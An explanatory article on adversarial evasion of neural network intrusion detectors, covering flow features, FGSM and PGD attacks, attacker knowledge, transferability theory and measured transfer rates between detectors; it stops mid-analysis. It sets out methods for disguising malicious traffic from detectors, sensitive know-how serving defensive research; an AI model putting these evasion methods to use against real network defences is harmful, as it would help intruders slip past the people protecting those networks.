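# Defending neural network intrusion detectors against adversarial inputs, and what attacks that work across models imply for defence

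## What does a neural intrusion detector see, and how can its input be altered to mislead it?

An intrusion detector watches the traffic on a computer network and labels it benign or malicious, so that security staff can investigate the malicious part or another device can block it. The oldest kind works from rules that people write. Many newer detectors use a model trained on past traffic, often a neural network, and they share a weakness that researchers first studied in spam filters and image recognition: someone who alters an input slightly and on purpose can make the model mislabel it. On a network the error that matters most is evasion, in which malicious traffic gets the label benign while the detector is in use. (Tampering with the training data beforehand, known as poisoning, is a separate problem.)

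Rule-based detection mostly relies on signatures, which are patterns taken from known attacks, such as a sequence of bytes that a particular piece of malware sends. The detector raises an alarm when traffic matches a signature. Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, credit this method with high precision and few false alarms, but it misses any attack that has no signature yet. Anomaly-based detection models normal traffic and treats departures from it as suspect, which catches some uncatalogued attacks but produces more false alarms. Neural networks appeal to designers of detectors that model normal traffic and of those that learn from labelled attacks, because the networks pick out useful combinations of measurements without an expert having to specify them. Official guidance is older than most of this work. NIST, which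 sets technical standards for the US government, published its *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* in 2007. It issued a draft revision in 2012 but later retired it because the comments on the draft no longer fitted the technologies or the threats.

### From packets to a label

Most neural detectors in evasion research take flows as input, not packets. A flow is the packets of one conversation between two machines, summarised as a row of numbers. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *CSE-CIC-IDS2018 on AWS*, a public dataset recorded on a purpose-built network, provides an example. On the afternoon of 14 February 2018, one machine spent an hour and a half guessing passwords for SSH, a remote-login service, on a victim server, using a dictionary of 90 million words. Each connection it opened left a short exchange of packets in the capture file.

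A program called CICFlowMeter then read the file. The first packet of a conversation fixes the directions: packets travelling the same way count as forward, and the replies count as backward. Under TCP, the protocol that SSH runs on, the flow normally ends when one side closes the connection. UDP has no closing step, so there the program waits for a timeout, for example 600 seconds. It then writes one row, with columns identifying the two machines, their ports and the protocol, followed by more than 80 measurements. These include:

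- the duration of the flow, and the packets and bytes sent in each direction;
- the mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation of packet sizes and of the gaps between packets;
- counts of the control flags that packets carry;
- how long the flow was active before going idle, and idle before becoming active again.

The row holds no payload. The passwords are gone, and what remains of the attack is its timing and its size.

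For training, each row also needs a correct label. The institute's staff labelled each flow by checking its addresses, ports and protocol against the schedule of attacks they had run, so "malicious" means roughly "from an attacking machine while it was attacking". A detector in use has no such schedule, so it relies on the model to predict the label. It turns live packets into rows in the same way and passes each row to the model, which returns a probability for each label. The detector then chooses the most probable one.

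Five datasets recur in this research:

- NSL-KDD (2009) is a cleaned-up version of a 1999 competition dataset, itself derived from simulated military network traffic.
- UNSW-NB15 (2015), from the University of New South Wales, mixes generated normal traffic with nine families of attack.
- CIC-IDS2017 holds five days of traffic from an earlier test network at the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity.
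- CSE-CIC-IDS2018 is its larger successor, with 50 attacking machines set against 420 machines and 30 servers.
- NF-UQ-NIDS, from the University of Queensland, converts four existing datasets to one shared set of features, so that researchers can compare models across networks.

All of these datasets come from test networks, and other researchers have since found faults in some. They also contain very uneven amounts of each kind of traffic. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms*, Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras count 16.8 million flows in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, of which 83.7% are benign. A detector that labelled every flow benign would therefore be nearly 84% accurate. A single flooding tool accounts for 686,012 flows, while SQL injection, an attack on the database behind a website, accounts for 87.

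### The models

The simplest neural detector is the multilayer perceptron. It passes the row through several layers of units, each of which takes a weighted sum of all the values from the previous layer and applies a simple non-linear function to it. A convolutional network slides small filters along the row and combines neighbouring values. Unlike neighbouring pixels in an image, neighbouring values in a flow record are adjacent only because of the order chosen for the columns, but convolutional networks still do well on flows. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of earlier steps, so it is better suited to a series of packets than to a single summary row.

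Zhang and colleagues built one detector of each kind: a perceptron with three hidden layers, a convolutional network with ten, and a hybrid that feeds five convolutional layers into a two-layer LSTM. All three took 65 features per flow and were trained on 80% of the dataset, then tested on the rest. When classifying flows as benign or malicious, each reached 98.7% accuracy and found about 95% of the malicious flows. The choice of architecture made almost no difference to ordinary performance, but it mattered considerably under attack.

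Neural detectors are usually compared with tree ensembles, chiefly random forests and gradient-boosted trees. These combine many decision trees, each a series of threshold tests, such as whether the flow lasted longer than three seconds. Tree ensembles perform well on tabular data. Their output changes in steps, so an attacker has no gradient to follow, and the two gradient attacks below do not apply to them directly. An attacker can still query them, or develop the alteration against a neural network and try it on the trees.

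### Adversarial examples

Let $x$ be the row for a malicious flow, with its features scaled to comparable ranges, and let $f$ be a detector that labels it correctly. An adversarial example is an altered row $x + \delta$ such that

$$f(x+\delta) = \text{benign}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

$\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single feature, and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Zhang and colleagues define their attacks in almost these terms. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses a more general form, in which $\delta$ must lie in a set $S$ of allowed alterations. Limiting the largest change is one way to choose $S$. The general form suits network traffic better, because the alterations open to an attacker there do not form a simple box around the original input.

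To find such a $\delta$, an attacker who has the model can reuse the machinery of training. Training measures the model's error on an example with a loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y$ for the correct label, and adjusts $\theta$ to bring the loss down. The attacker holds $\theta$ fixed and asks how the loss would change if each input feature moved a little. That is the gradient $\nabla_x L$. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, moves every feature by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

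$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model, whose output depends on a weighted sum $w^\top x$, to explain why one crude step can work. If each of $n$ features shifts by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum increases by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute value of the weights. This increase grows with the number of features, even though each feature changes by only $\varepsilon$. They argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. In their 2014 experiments on images of handwritten digits, the method made one type of neural network mislabel 89.4% of the altered images.

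By the same argument, an attacker may be able to shift a model's output less with flows than with images. A digit image in that experiment has 784 pixels, while the rows above have 65 features. With the same budget and the same average weight, the shift in a linear model's output would be about a twelfth as large. Models trained on short rows may well have larger weights, though, so only experiments can show how much of that advantage remains.

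If a detector has only two labels, raising the loss on "malicious" moves the input towards "benign". Some detectors also classify attacks by type, and raising the loss on the correct type may only change the prediction to another type of attack, which still sets off an alarm. An attacker facing such a detector would instead lower the loss on "benign".

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step on a smaller scale and recomputes the gradient each time:

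$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_{x+S}$ is the projection, which brings the result back to the nearest allowed point. Suppose a feature starts at 0.40, the budget is 0.05 and the step is 0.02. Three upward steps would take it to 0.46, and the projection returns it to 0.45. Each run usually starts from a random allowed point, and the attacker keeps the best of several runs.

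Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the runs ended at many different points with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, so a model that withstands PGD should withstand all such attacks. Their evidence came from two image datasets, and they allowed that isolated stronger examples might exist. The conjecture has held up well enough that *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

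Optimisation-based attacks, the best known of which is the Carlini-Wagner attack, search for the smallest alteration that changes the detector's label, whereas FGSM alters the input by a fixed amount. Query-based attacks use the detector's outputs on a series of trial inputs instead of the model's gradient.

### What the attacker knows

Both formulas require the model's parameters. NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. Few outsiders know that much about a detector on somebody else's network, but assuming they do tests a defence against the worst case. A black-box attacker has minimal knowledge or none, and can at most submit inputs and observe the results. Grey-box attacks fall in between. For instance, the attacker may know the architecture but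 not the parameters, or may have similar training data and know which features the detector computes. Knowing the features is plausible for flow-based detectors, since tools that compute flow features, such as CICFlowMeter, are public.

A black-box attacker can query the target model. Zhang and colleagues describe an attacker who sends a malicious flow, takes a reply from the victim (an acknowledgement packet, say) as a sign that it got through, then adjusts the flow and tries again. If the detector revealed its probabilities, the attacker could estimate the gradient by nudging each feature up and then down, which takes two queries per feature at every step. *A Comprehensive Review* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences for learned intrusion detectors, estimates that this method takes thousands of queries per example. An outsider will more often learn only whether traffic passed. With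 only that information, the five attacks that Zhang and colleagues ran against their benign-or-malicious detectors needed, on average, between 357 and about 95,000 queries per successful example, depending on the attack.

Those query counts come from submitting feature rows to a model in a laboratory. On a real network, each query would be another malicious flow and most would fail, so a defender could look for thousands of near-identical failures. If the detector alerted staff without blocking anything, the attacker would also get no feedback to learn from.

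Alternatively, the attacker can train a surrogate model on similar traffic, craft adversarial examples using full white-box access to it, and send them to the target model in the hope that they transfer, meaning that they mislead the target too. This can require no queries to the target, so watching for suspicious queries may not catch it.

### Why a flow is not an image

An image attack can change any pixel to any nearby value and still produce an image, but flow records allow far fewer changes. The purpose of the attack fixes some features. For example, a password-guesser who changes the destination port no longer reaches the login service. Other features depend on each other because the program computed them from the same packets. Bytes per second is the number of bytes divided by the duration, so changing one of the three means changing at least one other. The altered traffic must also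 still carry out the attack. A flood of requests can look more like ordinary traffic if it slows down, but if it slows too much, it is no longer a flood. NIST cites two research groups that tried attacks designed for continuous data, such as images, in constrained settings like these, and both found that the attacks produced infeasible examples.

Zhang and colleagues deal with this by letting an attack change only 22 of the 65 features. These are statistics on the gaps between packets in each direction, on active and idle time, and on the volume of bytes and packets in the opening window or in sub-flows. Each altered row must also pass four checks.

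- No feature may change by more than 20% of its original value.
- The mean, plus or minus one standard deviation, must stay between the minimum and the maximum.
- Every value must keep its sign.
- Where the standard deviation was zero, the mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation must all stay as they were.

A row that breaks any of these rules counts as a failed attack, whatever label the detector gives it. The first rule limits how much a feature can change in proportion to its starting value, so a feature that starts at zero cannot change.

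These checks make a row more plausible but don't show that real packets could produce it. Packets per second is among the 65 features but apparently not among the 22, so an attack can lengthen the gaps between packets without changing the packet rate. The backward gaps depend largely on how fast the victim's server replies, which the attacker can influence only indirectly. The second rule is also too strict, because genuine traffic can break it. Gaps of 0, 1, 1 and 1 seconds have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, which add up to more than the maximum of 1. Some alterations that real packets could produce will therefore have counted as failures. This is still a feature-space attack, which edits the numbers describing a flow, and its results may not carry over to a realisable attack, which uses packets that someone can actually send.

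### Counting evasions and false alarms

The attack success rate is the share of adversarial examples that a detector labels benign, but papers differ in which examples they count in the total. Zhang and colleagues divide by all 50,000 malicious flows they tried to disguise, including those for which the attack found no valid adversarial example. Excluding those flows would give a higher rate for the same attack. By their measure, their strongest attacks succeeded 35.7% of the time against the perceptron and the LSTM hybrid, and 21.9% against the convolutional network.

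The average success rate also hides differences between models and types of traffic. With most of the attacks, more than 90% of the flows from one slow denial-of-service tool evaded the perceptron, but none evaded the convolutional network. Disguising infiltration traffic succeeded around 56% of the time against each of the three models, but the version of the detectors that named attack types already classified 91% to 97% of infiltration flows as benign without any alteration. Success rates are therefore hard to interpret without the miss rate on unaltered traffic.

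The other measure is the false-alarm rate, the share of benign traffic labelled malicious. Small differences in this rate matter a lot because benign traffic is so plentiful. On a network with a million benign flows a day, a rate of 0.1% gives 1,000 false alarms a day, and a rate of 10% gives 100,000, or about 70 a minute. If the network also carries 100 malicious flows a day and the detector catches every one, about one alarm in eleven is real at the 0.1% rate, compared with about one in a thousand at 10%.

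Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, put this in terms of Bayes' theorem. With $I$ for an intrusion and $A$ for an alarm,

$$P(I \mid A) = \frac{P(I)\,P(A \mid I)}{P(I)\,P(A \mid I) + P(\neg I)\,P(A \mid \neg I)} .$$

Axelsson's example was a small installation producing a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions, so $P(I)$ is 0.00002. Even with perfect detection, only two thirds of alarms are real at a false-alarm rate of 0.001%, and about 2% are real at 0.1%. Lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% has a much smaller effect: at the 0.001% false-alarm rate, 58% of alarms would still be real. Axelsson expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore all of them. The same arithmetic applies to network flows, although his figures describe log records on 1990s machines.

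Even the undefended detectors above are noisy by this standard. The precision and detection rate that Zhang and colleagues report for their perceptron imply a false-alarm rate of about 0.6%, or about 6,000 false alarms a day on the million-flow network. A defence against adversarial examples that raised that rate by one percentage point would add 10,000 more a day, even when nobody was attacking.

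## Why can an attack built on one model mislead another?

A transferred attack works only if two separately trained models make some of the same mistakes. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that they often do. The researchers split 60,000 images of handwritten digits into two halves and trained a small network on each. They then altered a set of test images just enough for the first network to get every one wrong, and gave the same images to the second. It misclassified 5.9% of them, against 2.4% of images with random noise of about the same size. A network of a different design, trained on the same half as the first, misclassified 26.2%. Larger alterations in the same directions transferred much better. Enlarging them from about 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised those two networks' error rates to 43% and 98%, while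 random noise of that size still caused errors of under 3%.

Those networks were all fairly similar. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, tested transfer between different kinds of learner. On the same digits they trained a neural network, a logistic regression (which adds up weighted inputs), a support vector machine (which puts its boundary as far as possible from both classes), a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier (which copies the labels of the most similar training images). The support vector machine misclassified 91% of the adversarial examples made on the logistic regression, and the tree misclassified 87%. But the rates depended heavily on which model the examples were made on, ranging from 47% to 89% for the tree and from 0.8% to 38% for the neural network. Some of that variation may come from the attacks, since the alterations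 in examples made on the tree were only about a tenth as large as in those made on the neural network.

In these experiments, any wrong digit counted as a success. With many classes, it is much harder to make a second model give one particular wrong label. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), a survey, notes that the distinction between any wrong label and a particular one disappears for a detector with only two labels.

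### How much of an attack survives the move

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out how strongly a small alteration made on one model should affect another. Let $g = \nabla_x L$ be the gradient of the target model's loss at a malicious flow $x$, and let $\hat g$ be the surrogate's gradient at the same flow. A small alteration $\delta$ changes the target's loss by about $\delta^\top g$, which is each feature's change times the slope for that feature, added up. The attacker cannot see $g$ and uses $\hat g$ instead. Suppose the budget $\varepsilon$ now limits the overall (Euclidean) length of the alteration, not the largest change to any one feature. The best alteration against the surrogate is then a step of length $\varepsilon$ along its gradient:

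$$\hat\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g}{\|\hat g\|_2}.$$

On the target, that step has the effect

$$\Delta L \approx \hat\delta^\top g = \varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g^\top g}{\|\hat g\|_2} = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_2\cos\varphi,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker who knew the target would step along $g$ itself and gain $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the white-box effect that survives the transfer. At 90 degrees nothing survives, and at wider angles the alteration pushes the target towards the correct label.

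Two models' gradients would not align much by chance. The cosine between two random directions in a space of 65 features typically has a magnitude of around 0.1, and it is negative as often as positive. Frequent transfer therefore means that something is aligning the gradients.

A linear detector illustrates the role of the angle. It uses three features and labels a flow malicious if the score is above zero. The surrogate's weights are (2, 1, 0), so the attack lowers the first two features by 0.4 each and leaves the third unchanged.

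| Model | Weights | Change in score | A flow that scored 0.9 now scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | (2, 1, 0) | −0.8 − 0.4 = −1.2 | −0.3 (missed) |
| Target A | (1, 2, −1) | −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2 | −0.3 (missed) |
| Target B | (1, −2, 1) | −0.4 + 0.8 = +0.4 | 1.3 (caught) |

The two targets are equally exposed to a white-box attacker, who could lower either score by 1.6 without changing any feature by more than 0.4. The transferred attack gets past A but raises B's score, because B gives the second feature a negative weight. The cosine with the surrogate's weights is 0.73 for A and exactly 0 for B, so changing the features in proportion to the surrogate's weights would not change B's score. The attack in the table instead moves both features equally, as FGSM does, which raises B's score.

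The formula is only approximate for neural networks, because their slopes change as the input changes, but it still has practical consequences. The length of the target's gradient limits the damage from any small alteration, whatever its source, so a model whose output changes slowly with its input should be harder to mislead. Designers can encourage this with regularisation, which penalises large weights during training. The length of the surrogate's gradient cancels out, so only its direction matters. A surrogate that has fitted the quirks of its own training data will have a more erratic gradient, so a smoother surrogate's gradient should align better with those of most targets.

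Demontis and colleagues tested this on images of 8s and 9s, using six kinds of model, each in a simpler and a more complex version. They trained the targets on 5,900 images and the surrogates on 5,900 others, and never queried the targets. Where they could run a gradient attack, the simpler version of a model had smaller gradients and withstood white-box attacks better than the complex version. Attacks built on simpler surrogates also transferred better on average, even with only a fifth of the surrogate training data. The cosine between the surrogate's and target's gradients correlated with how close the transferred attack came to the white-box one. The main findings also held for Android malware, where the attack could only add features to a program and the classifiers ran at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

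A defender who tests only with examples from a large, loosely regularised surrogate may therefore underestimate the risk. The same finding is a reason to prefer smoother detectors, up to the point where they start to miss ordinary attacks. However, gradient length is not a reliable way to compare the vulnerability of different kinds of model. In the digit experiment, one of the logistic regressions had the longest gradients but was not the most vulnerable model.

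Random forests have no gradient for the formula to use, yet adversarial examples built on other models misled them on the digits. One tree checked whether a certain pixel was above 0.002, and the attack had raised it from 0 to 0.028. The forests were much more robust on the malware data, where the attack changed at most 30 of 5,000 features, so some trees probably tested none of the changed features.

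### Why the gradients line up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that near-linearity explains both why adversarial examples exist and why they transfer between models. If a model is nearly linear, any large enough step that goes partly in the direction of the loss gradient will mislead it. Adversarial examples then fill broad regions of the input space, and the regions of two models can easily overlap. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier suggested that adversarial examples might lie in tiny pockets scattered densely through the input space, like the rational numbers among the reals, but it is hard to see why two separately trained models would have the same pockets.

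They also proposed that the gradients agree because each network resembles the linear classifier that its training data would produce, and linear classifiers trained on different samples of the same task end up with similar weights. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, illustrates the second claim with two logistic regressions that learned similar weights from different sets of 3s and 7s.

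If near-linearity explains why attacks transfer, two models misled by the same example should often agree on the wrong label, and a strongly non-linear model should agree less often. Goodfellow and colleagues checked this in 2014 by testing adversarial examples made on a deep network against a linear classifier and a radial basis function network, which makes confident predictions only near patterns it has learned. On examples that both it and the deep network got wrong, the linear classifier chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The radial basis function network did so 54.3% of the time, which is still far above chance. It also matched the linear classifier's choice 53.6% of the time, which Goodfellow and colleagues took as a sign that even this network behaves partly linearly. They accepted that their hypothesis does not explain every shared mistake.

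Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how much two models' adversarial regions overlap. The gradient gives the single best direction, but weaker ones may also do. Suppose an alteration needs only a fraction $\alpha$ of the largest possible increase in loss to change the label. Under the same linear approximation, the number of mutually perpendicular directions that achieve this is

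$$k = \min\big(\lfloor 1/\alpha^2 \rfloor,\; d\big),$$

where $d$ is the number of features. If a fifth of the maximum effect is enough, there can be 25 such directions. For two fully connected networks trained on digits, the researchers found 44 working directions per image on the first network, on average, and 25 of them also misled the second. For two convolutional networks, only about 2 out of 15 transferred. In network traffic there is less room, since an attacker who can change 22 features has at most 22 perpendicular directions, and the dependencies between features reduce that further.

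Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance to each model's decision boundary, the surface where its label changes. In the adversarial direction, one network's boundary was 1.64 from a typical digit, and the boundaries of the two networks were only 0.32 apart. An attack that can move the digit by up to 5 easily crosses both boundaries. This probably explains why the enlarged alterations of 2013 transferred much better than the minimal ones.

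Tramèr and colleagues looked at the data to explain why the models' boundaries are so close. Without using any model, they shifted images of 3s and 7s towards the other class, along the line between the average 3 and the average 7. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39%, a fully connected network's from 99.3% to 43%, and a convolutional network's from 99.9% to 76%. The same method worked on Android malware. Changing fewer than 10 of 1,000 features, on average, cut accuracy from above 94% to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a neural network. On the digits, every linear or quadratic model they found that ignored the difference between the class averages had low accuracy. Models that do this task well therefore share a weakness, because they rely on that difference.

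They also constructed a case in which transfer fails. They added two central pixels, each either positive or negative, to the same images. The two pixels had the same sign in 7s and opposite signs in 3s. A linear model cannot use this pattern, because neither pixel alone indicates the digit, but a quadratic model multiplies pixels together and can classify the images from the pattern alone. On the original images, more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between the two kinds of model. With the extra pixels, both models were still easy to mislead, but alterations that misled one did not mislead the other.

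Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed a more general cause in the data. They use "feature" for any number that a model might compute from its input, so it could be one column of a flow record or a combination of many. With the label $y$ written as $+1$ or $-1$, a feature $f$ is useful but fragile (they say "non-robust") if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0 \quad\text{but}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in S}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] < 0 .$$

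A fragile feature helps to predict the label on ordinary inputs, but the worst allowed alteration turns it into evidence for the wrong label. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a model will use fragile features as readily as robust ones. Two models trained on similar data are likely to learn many of the same fragile features, and an alteration that reverses those features will mislead both.

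In their main experiment, they altered images slightly so that a standard network misclassified them, labelled each image with the wrong class the network had chosen, and trained a new network on the result. The whole training set looked mislabelled to a person, but the new network did well on ordinary images with correct labels, so the small alterations must have contained patterns that really do predict the class. When they instead built a training set that kept mainly the sturdy features, ordinary training produced considerably more robust models.

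This is good evidence that fragile features exist in image data and that models use them. It doesn't show that they cause every adversarial example, and Ilyas and colleagues cite another researcher's examples that don't depend on them. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that fragile features rely on the same underlying patterns as sturdy ones. If so, it may be hard to remove one kind without damaging the other.

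These explanations are largely compatible, but they differ on what would prevent transfer. If near-linearity is the main cause, a sufficiently non-linear model should resist transferred examples even when trained on the same data. If fragile features are the main cause, switching to another kind of model helps only when the new model relies on different features. The case with the extra pixels fits the second prediction better, because transfer stopped once the quadratic model had a signal that the linear one could not use. Shared adversarial directions would be expected under either explanation.

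### What detectors have in common

Flow-based detectors often start from the same precomputed features, because their designers use the same programs to compute them. Image classifiers, by contrast, have to learn their own features from pixels. Researchers also train flow-based detectors on the same few datasets. If an attack tool in one of those datasets sends packets at a characteristic pace, any detector trained on it may learn to rely on that pace, even if an attacker could easily change it.

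In *Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2024; not the Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras of the previous section) looked for such columns. They called a column fragile if it contributed a lot to a detector's predictions and altering it alone often made an attack succeed. The total time between forward packets was fragile for both botnet and flooding traffic in CIC-IDS2017. When they divided its range into 14 bins, the malicious flows all fell into one bin, while the benign flows were spread over all 14. A detector trained on this column can score well by treating one narrow band as malicious and everything else as benign, but a small change in timing is then enough to move a malicious flow out of the band. Three different models trained on fragile columns all labelled most of the range benign, which suggests that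 the weakness comes more from the columns than from any particular model.

Most flows with the urgent-data flag set were malicious, but clearing the flag did not make a flow look benign, because it was often clear in malicious traffic too.

Zhang, Han and colleagues then tested whether models with the same fragile columns are vulnerable to the same attacks. They measured overlap as the number of columns fragile for both models divided by the number fragile for at least one. With a neural detector called AlertNet as the surrogate, the attack success rate was 35% at an overlap of 0.42 and 92% at an overlap of 0.5. Across all five surrogates, more overlap generally went with more transfer, as Ilyas and colleagues' explanation predicts. The evidence is weak, however, because five surrogates are few and such a large jump for such a small increase in overlap suggests that something else differed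 between the targets.

Removing the fragile columns one by one steadily reduced the attack's success until it barely worked. This result is partly built into the definition, since a column counted as fragile only if altering it helped an attack. Models trained only on fragile columns were still highly accurate, which is more informative because it shows that a detector can score well on a test set while depending entirely on things an attacker can easily change. These were feature-space attacks, although the researchers kept related columns consistent with each other.

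Attacks do not always transfer between models that use the same columns, either. On two sets of flows from CIC-IDS2017, fewer than 4% of the adversarial examples made on a perceptron evaded a gradient-boosted tree model. Zhang, Han and colleagues attribute this to trees and neural networks having very different decision boundaries. We would also expect poor transfer here if near-linearity explains transfer, because the output of a tree model changes in steps. The same is true if fragile features explain it, provided the trees depended on different columns or combinations of columns from the perceptron.

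## How often do attacks transfer between intrusion detectors?

Published transfer rates between intrusion detectors range from 0% to 100%, sometimes within a single study. Some of this variation reflects real differences between attacks, detectors and datasets, and the rest comes from differences in what each study counts.

A transfer rate is the share of altered flows that mislead the target, out of those that already mislead the surrogate. The attack success rate on the target is the share of all altered flows that mislead it. If 20% of an attacker's altered flows mislead the surrogate, and 70% of those also mislead the target, the transfer rate is 70% but only 14% of the altered flows get through.

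Ordinary misses can inflate both measures. No detector catches every malicious flow, and an altered flow that the target would have missed anyway looks just like a successful transfer. Suppose a target misses a share $m$ of malicious flows as they are, and a share $a$ of the same flows after alteration. Among the flows it used to catch, the share that now gets through is at least

$$\frac{a-m}{1-m}.$$

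The bound is exact if every flow missed before alteration is still missed afterwards. If a detector misses 50% of attack flows before alteration and 60% afterwards, the attack success rate is 60%, but the alteration may have hidden only a fifth of the flows the detector used to catch. None of the studies below describes removing already-missed flows before counting. This matters little for a detector that misses 1% of unaltered attacks, but a great deal for one that misses half.

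### Three detectors trained on the same traffic

Rigaki's 2017 thesis, *Adversarial deep learning against intrusion detection classifiers*, was an early experiment. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) reports that the thesis tested decision trees, random forests, support vector machines and a vote among models. The attacks were FGSM and JSMA; JSMA is a gradient method that changes only the most influential features. Neither attack can run directly on a tree, so the examples used against the trees must have come from another model. The vote did not reliably outperform single models.

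Zhang and colleagues later measured transfer in every direction between their three detectors, which were trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. They used five query-based attacks to produce examples that got past one detector, then counted how many also got past each of the others.

| Made on | Tried on | Passed, benign-or-malicious detection | Passed, attack-type detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | Convolutional network | 22% | 77% |
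| Perceptron | LSTM hybrid | 29% | 40% |
| Convolutional network | Perceptron | 70% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | LSTM hybrid | 47% | 30% |
| LSTM hybrid | Perceptron | 46% | 90% |
| LSTM hybrid | Convolutional network | 49% | 89% |

Transfer rates depend on the direction of transfer, but no architecture is always the better source. In benign-or-malicious detection, examples made on the convolutional network evaded the perceptron about three times as often as the reverse. When the same two architectures classified the type of attack, examples made on the perceptron transferred more often.

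Much of the first asymmetry arises from differences in which kinds of traffic each detector was bad at recognising. Nearly 60% of the examples that got past the perceptron came from a slow denial-of-service tool, a botnet and password guessing against the file-transfer service FTP. The convolutional network was very good at recognising all three, and even attacks aimed directly at it disguised fewer than 1% of those flows. It was weak against infiltration traffic and a flooding tool called HOIC, which together supplied about two thirds of the examples made on it, but the perceptron was weak against both of these too.

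Transfer rates between the same detectors therefore depend on the mix of traffic tested. Zhang and colleagues drew about 5,200 flows from each of nine kinds of attack, although the most common kind has about 16 times as many flows in the dataset as the rarest.

Far fewer of the attacker's flows got through than a reader might infer from the table. On average, the five attacks got 33.8% of flows past the perceptron and 19.8% past the convolutional network. If the table weights the attacks equally, an attacker who worked on the perceptron would get about 7% of all flows past the convolutional network, compared with 19.8% by attacking it directly. An attacker who worked on the convolutional network would get about 14% past the perceptron, compared with 33.8% by attacking it directly. Attackers without access to the target therefore had around 60% fewer successes, though many flows still got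 through.

The 90% figure likewise falls to about 13% when measured against all the attacker's flows, because the attacks disguised only about 14% of flows on the LSTM hybrid when that model classified flows by attack type.

Flows that the target already missed also account for part of that 90%. About half of the examples made on the LSTM hybrid were infiltration flows, and the perceptron labelled 97% of unaltered infiltration flows benign. But even if every infiltration example passed, around 80% of the rest must also have passed to give 90% overall. Most of the rest came from HOIC, which the perceptron recognised almost perfectly when unaltered, so the two detectors do share a weakness there.

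The 22% transfer rate from the perceptron to the convolutional network is more doubtful. Infiltration traffic made up about 17% of the perceptron's adversarial examples in benign-or-malicious detection. Zhang and colleagues do not report how much unaltered infiltration traffic those detectors missed. If they missed most of it, as the versions that classify attack types did, ordinary misses could explain most of the 22%.

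### One surrogate and fourteen other detectors

Alatawi used a single surrogate and a much wider range of targets. The data were 6.3 million flows from NF-UQ-NIDS, 82% of them benign, with twenty kinds of attack merged into one malicious label. The surrogate was a feed-forward neural network with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. Alatawi ran eight feature-space attacks on it and tested the resulting adversarial inputs on fifteen detectors: the surrogate, another neural network, and thirteen tree-based, linear and probabilistic models. All fifteen were trained on the same 80% of the data.

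Success rates varied widely by attack. PGD, FGSM and DeepFool, which repeatedly estimates the shortest way across the decision boundary, had median success rates of 82% to 88% across the detectors. HopSkipJump, which needs only a model's decisions, averaged 53%, and a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that keeps the overall size of the change small averaged 47%. JSMA and a Carlini-Wagner version that limits the largest change to any one feature had the lowest medians.

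One likely reason is the size of the change each attack makes to an example, since larger changes also transferred better in the experiments with digits. FGSM and PGD use all or most of their budget, while attacks that look for the smallest sufficient change stop just past the surrogate's boundary. Stopping there may also have lowered the rates in Zhang and colleagues' table. For three of their five attacks, the perceptron's average confidence that a disguised flow was benign was only about 57%.

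DeepFool does not fit this explanation, because it also aims for a small change to the input, but its examples may not have been very subtle. Alatawi trained a second model to recognise which attack had produced an example, and the model identified examples from DeepFool, FGSM and PGD almost perfectly.

Averaged over the fifteen detectors, the share of malicious flows caught fell from 87% to 67%. That understates the damage, because the second figure covers a test set in which 230,879 of the malicious flows were unaltered and only 205,224 were altered. If the detectors still caught 87% of the unaltered flows, they caught only about 44% of the altered ones, since

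$$\frac{0.67 \times 436{,}103 - 0.87 \times 230{,}879}{205{,}224} \approx 0.44 .$$

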